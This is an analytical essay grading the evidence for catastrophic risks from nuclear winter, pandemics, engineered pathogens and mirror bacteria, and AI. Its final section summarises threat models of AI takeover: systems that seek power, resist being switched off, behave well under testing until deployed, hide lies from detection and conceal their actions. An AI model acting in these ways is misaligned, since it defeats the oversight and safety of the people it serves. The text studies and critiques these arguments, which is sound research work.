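1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
2. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight.
3. Hot air carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the clouds and rain.
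4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so temperatures and rainfall drop.
5. Crops fail for several years.
6. Stocks, trade and other foods cannot make up the loss, and people starve.

The height in step 3 is crucial because rain and other processes clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. The physics of how soot there causes cooling is fairly well understood. Tegmark describes a 2007 simulation by Alan Robock and colleagues in which a war between the United States and Russia put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, summers in much of the main farmland of North America, Europe, Russia and China became about 20°C colder for two years. A decade later, the cooling was still about half as great.

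The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is much less certain. Researchers estimate it by multiplying five quantities: the area that burns, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the soot produced per kilogram burned, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If each could be half or double its central estimate, the highest result would be about a thousand times the lowest. The errors would usually partly cancel out, but the range would still be wide.

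### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged the standard estimates in 2018. They studied a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Earlier researchers had assumed that such a war would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team instead simulated the fire, using the layout of a suburban part of Atlanta, and fed the results into a climate model. Most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to last, and the team concluded that such a war was unlikely to cause a nuclear winter.

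Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the team had picked an area with too little to burn. Dense city centres hold more fuel, and fires there could merge into a firestorm, a huge blaze that drives a column of hot air upwards. Reisner's team stood by its conclusion. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel the cities held. With little fuel the soot would stay low, but with a lot it would reach the stratosphere and cool the planet for several years.

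Real fires give some support to each side. The bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the similar bombing of Nagasaki did not. In 1991 Carl Sagan, who helped originate the theory of nuclear winter, warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and its effects were regional. In 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires entered the stratosphere, where heating by sunlight raised it from about 12 km to 23 km over two months. This confirmed that sunlight can make soot rise further once it is high enough, though the smoke came from forests rather than cities.

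The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Reisner's result concerns a regional war with small weapons, so it does not show that thousands of larger weapons would have no effect on the climate. Neither side has a full-scale test to cite.

The National Academies committee did not say which side was right. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well but know much less about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It found that fuel in cities is poorly mapped, that soot emissions are highly uncertain, and that the removal of soot by rain is a major unknown. It concluded that these gaps prevent precise calculations of a given war's outcomes. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

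The committee ran no models of its own, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel is now studying the full effects of nuclear war. The UN's last study of the subject dates from 1988, according to *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (Cetto, 2025), by the physicist who chairs the panel. Its 21 members work in three groups, which cover physical effects, people and ecosystems, and economies and governments. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that 144 countries voted for the panel in committee and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. In April 2026, the UN's disarmament chief said she expected the final report in 2027 (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*).

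### From cooling to famine

The best-known estimate of famine after a nuclear war comes from a 2022 paper in Nature Food by Lili Xia and colleagues. They simulated how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect the climate, crops, fisheries and livestock. They assumed that international trade in food would stop, then calculated how many people each country could no longer feed by the end of the second year. Three of their six scenarios are below.

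| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

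The headline figure of more than 5 billion deaths comes from the last row, which assumes 4,400 weapons. That is more than the 4,012 warheads deployed worldwide in January 2026, and more than twice as many as in the National Academies' largest scenario. The second row assumes 500 weapons, which is also well above the Academies' 150 for a regional war. Fewer weapons would usually produce less soot, though the amount would also depend on how many hit cities.

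Xia's team assumed an amount of soot rather than calculating it from a simulation of the fires, so if Reisner's team is right about how little soot rises, the first row greatly overstates the famine. The calculation estimates how many people would go hungry if a given amount of soot reached the stratosphere and trade stopped.

People might also respond better than the scenarios assume, by eating crops now grown for animals, planting hardier varieties, or producing food from seaweed and other unusual sources. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* argues that the long-term death toll depends crucially on such changes, and calls for field trials that grow food under simulated nuclear winter conditions. But the response could also be worse. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in water, power and finance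 far from the explosions, when governments were least able to cope.

### Extinction

The evidence that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people is strong, and the case that it could kill billions is serious but disputed. The evidence that it could cause human extinction is far weaker. Even in the worst scenario from Xia's team, a billion or more people survive, and some countries in the Southern Hemisphere, notably Australia, could still produce a good deal of food. All the explosions in the National Academies' scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere.

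Human extinction would require the survivors of a nuclear war to die out later, through some combination of cold, disease, conflict and lost technology. Nobody has a tested model of that. Toon points out that the asteroid of 66 million years ago caused environmental changes similar to those a nuclear war could cause, though more extreme, and wiped out about 75% of known species. Tegmark argues that, given the uncertainty about smoke, there is no basis for claiming that today's arsenals are small enough to guarantee the survival of most humans. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't address whether the last survivors would die out.

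Public statements often blur this difference. Nakamitsu told diplomats that everyone knew a nuclear war would have "devastating, even existential consequences", although the UN panel had not yet reported. Benton's *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026), about a study by a Lancet commission, softens the headline's "humanity" to "humanity as we know it" in its first sentence.

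| Link | Main support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Source: nuclear arsenals | Warhead counts, tests and the bombing of two cities | Strong |
| Triggering event: a decision to launch | 80 years without a war, records of false alarms, and fault trees | Strong that false alarms occur, weak on the chance of war |
| Spread to global scale: escalation, then soot in the stratosphere | Scenarios, fire models and climate models | Weak for escalation and soot, moderate for the cooling that a given amount of soot would cause |
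| Mass harm: explosions and famine | Measured weapon effects, and models of crops and food supply | Strong for hundreds of millions of deaths in a large war, moderate to weak for billions |
| Failure to recover | Expert judgement | Weak |

Asteroid impacts are rare enough to limit the risk from asteroids, but no similar limit applies to nuclear war. The chance of a war may be several per cent a year or a tiny fraction of one per cent, so the risk of the worst outcomes depends heavily on escalation, soot and recovery, the steps that researchers understand least.

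## Pandemics: a long natural record and a little-known engineered threat

Pandemics have repeatedly killed more than 10 million people, which no nuclear war, asteroid or AI system has done. But nearly all the evidence comes from natural diseases. Nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen ever caused a pandemic, so estimates of the engineered threat must rely on laboratory accidents, old weapons programmes and arguments from biology.

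### Deaths in past pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected published estimates of the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. Their range for the Black Death is 75 to 200 million deaths. The midpoint is about 35% of everyone then alive, and the same share of today's population would be 2.7 billion people. Their range for the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 is 17 to 100 million deaths.

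They finished their list in April 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about 133,500 people. The World Health Organization later estimated that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. That estimate would put COVID-19 over the 10 million threshold too, but death tolls are very uncertain even for events that we know happened.

### From four centuries of epidemics to a yearly chance

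The best-known attempt to turn this history into probabilities is by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, a paper in the journal PNAS. They adapted a method first developed for extreme rainfall:

1. They listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They knew the death toll and duration of 182, and knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people. For the other 105 they had only dates. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs changed the course of later epidemics.
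2. They calculated each epidemic's intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by its length in years and by the world population.
3. They fitted a curve to show what share of epidemics reach any given intensity. At the upper end, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.
4. They counted how many epidemics occurred each year. If one epidemic has a probability P of staying below some intensity, then n independent epidemics all stay below it with probability Pⁿ. Averaging this over a 20-year period and subtracting the result from 1 gives the yearly chance that at least one epidemic reaches that intensity.

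Under the fitted curve, any single epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of being as intense as the 1918 influenza. The method currently counts only about one new epidemic every three years, so the yearly chance is about 0.11%, or roughly 11% per century. Since 1600 the yearly chance has varied between 0.11% and 0.89%, mainly because the number of epidemics has varied ninefold.

These are corrected figures. In March 2023, PNAS published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, which more than doubled the estimated average intervals between events.

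| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Interval as first published | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in its first 72 weeks | 0.33 | 59 years | 129 years |
| COVID-19 with no countermeasures | 2.63 | 209 years | 523 years |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 5.7 | 400 years | 879 years |

The middle row is based on the assumption that lockdowns, contact tracing and similar measures prevented seven out of eight deaths. According to the corrected figures, a person who lives to 100 has a 17% chance of experiencing a pandemic that intense. The first version gave this chance as 38%, and that number still appears in the paper's summary box.

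The first version also gave a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years for an event like 1918. The corrected estimate of 879 years is far outside that interval. Marani's team had calculated it by randomly changing each historical observation by up to 50%, which allows for bad records but not for model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is wrong.

Starting in 1600 also leaves out the Black Death, so the curve was fitted without the worst case in recorded history. By Cirillo and Taleb's midpoint and dates, it was nearly three times as intense as the 1918 pandemic. Future risk may also differ from the past, because new diseases have been emerging from animals more often as people change the environment. Marani and colleagues calculate that if the rate tripled, an event like 1918 would recur about every 292 years. Still, these estimates draw on hundreds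 of epidemics, while those for nuclear war draw on 80 years without one.

### Heavy tails

Averages are less informative for epidemics than for quantities like adult height. The tallest of 72 people adds little more to their combined height than anyone else, but four of the 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for about four-fifths of all the deaths. The median epidemic in the list killed 76,000 people, while the average was 4.9 million.

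The epidemics on the list up to 1300 killed an average of about 7.4 million people each. Adding the Black Death alone raises that average to 19 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total.

Under a power law, which is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that an epidemic kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), where a larger ξ (xi) means a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62 for epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. With that value, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. When ξ is 1 or more, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of observed cases never stabilizes because a larger event eventually raises it.

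An epidemic cannot kill more people than there are, so the true average death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the death tolls before fitting the curve, which hardly changed ordinary values but stretched those close to the whole world population towards infinity. They then converted the result back. For epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million from simply averaging the cases. They want governments to plan for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest seas.

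The data do not prove that the tail is this heavy. ξ stayed above 1 when Cirillo and Taleb varied the death tolls by 20% and when they left out up to seven epidemics at a time, but the standard error of their main estimate is 0.52, so values below 1 remain possible. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. A log-normal has a finite average, and its tail eventually falls faster than a power law's. Corral found that it explained the data equally well. Artificial epidemics that he generated from it also passed the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used to detect a power law. The power law was competitive with the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

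So the historical record is good evidence that planners should not rely on the average epidemic. It is much weaker evidence about an epidemic several times worse than any on the list, because the two curves diverge at that size and there are no cases to show which is right.

### Extending a curve to everyone alive

Terrorist attacks are a useful test of how far one can extend such a curve, because so many are on record. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed more than ten people, death tolls fitted a power law well. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest. Even so, Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that large during those 40 years.

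*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), one of several responses, questioned using history alone to predict rare events. Clauset and Woodard replied in a *Rejoinder* that the pattern was so regular that the frequency of small attacks might give accurate estimates for large ones.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended a fit of this kind, based on more than 13,000 incidents, to an attack that kills the whole human race. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause human extinction in the next 50 years. Titotal recommends not taking this number very seriously. The largest attacks in the data are about a thousand times the size of the smallest, and the line has to be extended to attacks about ten million times larger still. If the line curved down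 very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand or more times lower.

The slope has also changed over the years, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Extending the line from 3,000 deaths to 8 billion at the steepest slope gives a probability about four billion times smaller than at the shallowest.

Extrapolating from past attacks has a more basic problem, which better statistics would not solve. Bombs and guns kill people near them, so an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would need something that spreads by itself. The record contains no attack of that kind, so data on thousands of bombings and shootings are not enough to estimate how likely one is.

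Marani's team extended its own curve in a similar way. In an April 2021 conference abstract, it estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine took a year. That is nearly a 1% chance per century. But a pandemic that killed half the world in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 pandemic, the most intense in the data. The estimate is not in the main text of the PNAS paper, and it predates the correction that more than doubled the other intervals.

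### What stands in for a record of engineered pandemics

Laboratory accidents are the closest thing to a precedent for an engineered pandemic. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to strains from the early 1950s caused a mild pandemic. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because a virus circulating in nature for over 20 years would have changed more. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the outbreak didn't spread further because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory.

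These cases show that pathogens escape and that one of human origin may already have spread worldwide. An escaped pathogen as bad as the 1918 influenza would be a global catastrophe. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) describes a thousand-page report that the US government commissioned in 2014 on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The report modelled outcomes of up to 80 million deaths but did not mention extinction.

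State bioweapons programmes show what determined governments could do with twentieth-century science. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the Soviet programme in *The Precipice* (2020) as the largest, with 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories and, reportedly, over 20 tons each of smallpox and plague. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of high risk estimates, objects that Ord leaves out how poorly the programme performed. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that, in 20 years, it had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Both descriptions can be true, because a programme can fail to make a useful weapon, which has to be controllable, and still make something that would be disastrous if it got out.

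Evidence about private groups is thinner. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members, some with advanced training in chemistry and biology. By Ord's count, it killed 22 people in nerve gas attacks, but it failed to make a weapon from anthrax. Ord cites the cult as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, while Thorstad says the research record clearly contradicts this. Ord worries more that cheaper biotechnology, and perhaps AI, will give more people the ability to cause a pandemic, eventually including someone who wants to. Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, whom Thorstad quotes, expect any real bioterrorist to use a mediocre strain and crude methods, and to cause far fewer casualties than in the usual scenarios.

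### Mirror bacteria

The most specific warning about a pathogen worse than anything in nature concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal Science against creating a mirror bacterium, and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not attack it. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes the group as writing "We cannot rule out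 a scenario" in which a mirror bacterium spreads across many ecosystems and fatally infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the case against doing so draws largely on existing experiments and established biology. Chemists have worked with mirror molecules for decades and know that the body often cannot recognise or break them down. Scientists can only infer how a whole mirror organism would behave, and there are reasons to doubt the inference. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might also make it harder to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life").

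The warning is more credible because several members of the group had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds, so they had something to lose by publishing it. The group estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

Other scientists and institutions have since taken up the warning. The Ukrainian outlet Focus, in *"Дзеркальне життя" — дуже погана ідея* ("'Mirror life' is a very bad idea"), reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed mirror life was a very bad idea. KZ24 reports that in 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General warned of potentially catastrophic consequences. It also reports that RAND proposed a strategy in July of that year to stop anyone anywhere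 from creating mirror life, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss safeguards. Most of the proposals would ban only work towards a living mirror cell and would still allow mirror molecules in medicine.

The warning has so far persuaded influential people to consider a worldwide ban, even though there has been no accident, no experiment on a living specimen and no agreed probability.

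### The dispute over extinction

Ord estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered one will. Thorstad argues that Ord has not properly supported either estimate.

Ord and Thorstad agree on most of the facts about natural pandemics. Plague killed between a quarter and a half of the people in some regions without ending civilisation there. Thorstad adds that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of a mammal species dying out from disease, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord says that the long survival of humans and similar species rules out a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century, but he thinks most of the remaining danger comes from a permanent collapse. Thorstad replies that Ord has merely changed what he needs to prove, and doubts that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would produce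 even one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes answered in the comments that Thorstad should instead imagine new natural diseases emerging 10,000 times, since a few of them might be much deadlier than COVID-19.

Thorstad mainly objects that Ord's evidence on engineered pandemics falls short of his conclusion. Laboratory escapes could cause another 1918, and some groups may want mass death, but neither fact shows that anyone could make a pathogen that ends civilisation. Ord also suggests that deaths from biological weapons may follow a power law, in which case a short record with few deaths would not show that the risk is low. Thorstad replies that even the power-law estimate most favourable to Ord in the published literature is orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 30. Given the terrorism example, power laws should not count for much on either side.

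Other sceptics calculate that if about 7,000 people are enough for humanity to recover, a disease could prevent recovery only by killing more than 99.9999% of the population, directly or through its aftermath. The deadliest diseases known to spread between people kill up to about 90% of those infected. Quarantine would protect some places, and the same advances in biology that make pathogens easier to engineer also speed up vaccines and treatments.

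Defenders of higher estimates point out that Ord's 1 in 30 includes a permanent collapse, which would require far fewer than 99.9999% of people to die. They also point out that states have sought catastrophic biological weapons, which counters the argument that nobody would want them. Finally, specialists who know how a pathogen could be made worse have good reason not to publish the details, so the public case may look weaker than the private one. This last reply is reasonable, but accepting it means trusting evidence that outsiders cannot check.

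Mirror bacteria strengthen the case for concern in a way that Thorstad could not have considered in 2023. An organism that lived in soil and water and infected crops would not need to pass from person to person, so quarantine would do less to stop it. This answers some of the objections about survivors in isolated places, but only if whole mirror bacteria would behave as the evidence from mirror molecules suggests, and it does not justify the 1 in 30 estimate.

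Thorstad overstates his evidence when he calls his view the expert consensus, because, as critics have pointed out, he relies on a few papers and panels. His claim that nobody has demonstrated a path from present knowledge to human extinction is better supported.

| Link | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Strong: known diseases and their animal hosts | Moderate for enhanced versions of known pathogens, weak for entirely new organisms |
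| Triggering event | Strong: hundreds of recorded epidemics | Strong that pathogens escape from laboratories, weak on the chance of a deliberate pandemic |
| Spread to global scale | Strong: 1918 and COVID-19 | Moderate: natural pandemics and probably the influenza of 1977 |
| Mass harm | Strong for tens of millions of deaths, weak for billions | Moderate for tens of millions by comparison with natural diseases, weak for billions |
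| Failure to recover | Weak, and past recoveries count against it | Weak |

The case for extreme risk from engineered pathogens rests on a technology that nobody has built yet, incidents that stopped well short of catastrophe, and specialists' judgement. Advocates offer much the same kinds of evidence for AI risk. An engineered virus would spread from person to person and make people ill, as natural viruses have always done. This gives critics of AI risk a good reason to rate the two risks differently on spread and mass harm, but not on human extinction.

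## The proposed pathways from AI to catastrophe

Unlike a virus, an AI system has no natural route to mass death, so anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe has to propose one. Many prominent warnings don't include one. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned of malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control, but conceded "a lack of consensus" about how exactly such risks arise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still described such routes mostly in general terms, such as a rogue system that might "centralize power in a way that would bring down civilization".

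Most of the more careful published accounts fit one of four threat models. People could use AI to cause mass harm, misaligned systems could seize control, humans could gradually lose influence, or AI could worsen an existing danger such as nuclear war. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step in such an account needs its own argument, because evidence that AI can cause serious harm is not evidence for the whole path to extinction. They also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but can no longer control the direction of their civilisation.

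### People using AI to cause mass harm

The simplest model starts with someone who wants to kill many people but lacks the skill. Its fullest general statement is an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, or CAIS, which lists engineered pandemics among the ways people could deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm. The others include propaganda, censorship, surveillance, and the release of an AI system to pursue harmful goals on its own. The pandemic version runs as follows:

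1. An AI system with expert knowledge of biology becomes available to the public, or someone steals it.
2. A person or group uses it to overcome an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them, and releases a pathogen.
3. The pathogen spreads from person to person around the world.
4. It kills a large number of people, and more die as essential services break down.
5. The survivors fail to rebuild.

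AI matters only in steps 1 and 2. The remaining steps are the same as in the case for engineered pandemics, and the last step is again the vaguest.

Step 2 is also less specific than it looks. Public accounts usually claim that AI would make a weapon easier to produce, without specifying which obstacle it would remove. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a weapon from anthrax even though its members included trained scientists, so a complete account would explain which of the cult's mistakes an AI adviser would have caught. Specialists may keep those details secret, but evaluators can still study them in private.

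### Misaligned systems seizing control

The logic of a takeover is clearest in a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises. Each assumes the ones before it, and he gives a probability for each:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems make plans and model what they could do with power over people.
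2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
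6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The argument relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any aim. An AI system is more likely to complete its task if it has more money and computing power and nobody can switch it off, so it may seek these advantages even if it is not hostile to people. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or outwit the people containing it.

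Carlsmith worries more about systems that perform very well in tests than about visibly failing ones, which few people would knowingly deploy. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or win an election for whoever hired them, someone would let them do it, even knowing that they did not care about helping humans. A system that could tell what its testers were looking for would also have a reason to behave well until they deployed it.

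People might still notice the problem in time, because weaker systems would probably misbehave first, in ways that are easier to catch. Carlsmith calls these early failures warning shots, but he argues against relying on them. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only train it to avoid the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts people would stop, so warning shots could become rarer as the danger grew.

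The vaguest step in Carlsmith's argument is from premise 4, where AI failures cause a trillion dollars of damage, to premise 5, where AI permanently controls the whole world. COVID-19 cost the world economy several times that much, and governments stayed in power. Carlsmith devotes only about two of his roughly 50 pages to how separate failures could turn into permanent global control. He also does not assume that AI improves suddenly or that one system dominates the rest, which makes his argument more general but leaves it less clear how this step would happen.

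In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that fills in the missing step. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as an attempt at a detailed prediction, with a decision point near the end of 2027 after which humanity may or may not die out.

In the story, an American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Late in 2027 the company's researchers find signs that their best system is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee slows down, and people keep control of AI. In the other the company carries on, and the system designs a successor that serves the system's own aims. Governments come to depend on this successor for advice and let it build an economy run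 by robots. In mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons and the survivors with drones.

The detail makes the scenario easier to test, because readers can compare its early steps with real events. They can also see that the committee had a chance to stop the sequence. But adding a date to a claim only makes it checkable and gives no extra reason to believe it. The biological weapons are the most memorable part and perhaps the least important, because people have already lost the means to resist by the time they are used.

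### Gradual loss of human influence

Some researchers think people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest statement of this view. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. AI could weaken that dependence in stages:

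1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most kinds of work.
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that do not. Workers lose their income and the power to strike.
3. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, while AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
4. AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people cannot afford necessities.
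5. People no longer have any means of reversing the change.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the early steps in some detail. For example, they expect people to stop investing in skills that AI might soon replace, which would speed up the replacement. They also argue that harmful ideologies have always been limited because a society that ruined itself could not go on spreading its ideas. That limit would disappear if AI systems could spread an ideology without human believers.

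The step to mass harm is the vaguest. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through shares or government payments while losing their say in how the economy runs. They suggest that competition for resources could then lead to mass death, and say that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of a similar path, from widespread AI to lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. This path needs an explanation of why governments would stop supporting people without work and why billions of desperate people would fail to force a change.

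*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could reduce the sales and political support that AI companies depend on, and so slow that process.

### AI making nuclear war more likely

AI could also raise the chance of a war fought with weapons that already exist. James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) is the fullest treatment of this pathway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on it to describe several ways this could happen.

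Faster, automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several have said they will not, but the Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" that could automate part of the decision to retaliate. Leaders might also put too much trust in an AI adviser that misses things people grasp intuitively or that an enemy has manipulated.

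If a nuclear-armed country believed that a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the belief was wrong. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues also consider an attack to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power risking war over research that looks harmless, but think it might if the rival's AI was visibly improving very fast.

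Once a war has started, the remaining steps to catastrophe are the same as in any nuclear war, and the vaguest is again the failure to recover. AI would mainly change how the war starts. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree already has inputs for decision time and for the chance that leaders act on a false alarm. An analyst could adjust these to represent AI, but nobody knows by how much. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because AI might also reduce misjudgements and help countries monitor arms control agreements, as Rendall and colleagues accept.

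### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out exactly how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. It considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

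The team examined three tools that AI might use to cause human extinction. It found no plausible way to do so with nuclear weapons, even if AI could launch every warhead in the world. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss because the team could not rule them out as an extinction risk, though it also could not determine whether extinction was likely, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, which should be enough for the species to recover. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, but an AI would still have to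 reach communities that had cut themselves off.

The third tool was greenhouse gases. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere habitable. It called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of its hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

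The team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launches or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last condition is hard to meet, because a pandemic that killed most people would also kill the engineers who run power stations and data centres. But the team noted that an AI might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against communities that had escaped a pandemic.

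RAND's three scenarios all require intent, but other researchers dispute that a catastrophe would need it. Rendall and colleagues worry most about a system that harms people as a by-product, for instance by using resources they need. Such a system could take over farmland and energy supplies without aiming to kill anyone. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project, built by engineers who have nothing against ants.

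The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that control matters more than the means of killing. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, because a show of force is usually enough. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why a future AI would use only the three tools RAND had considered.

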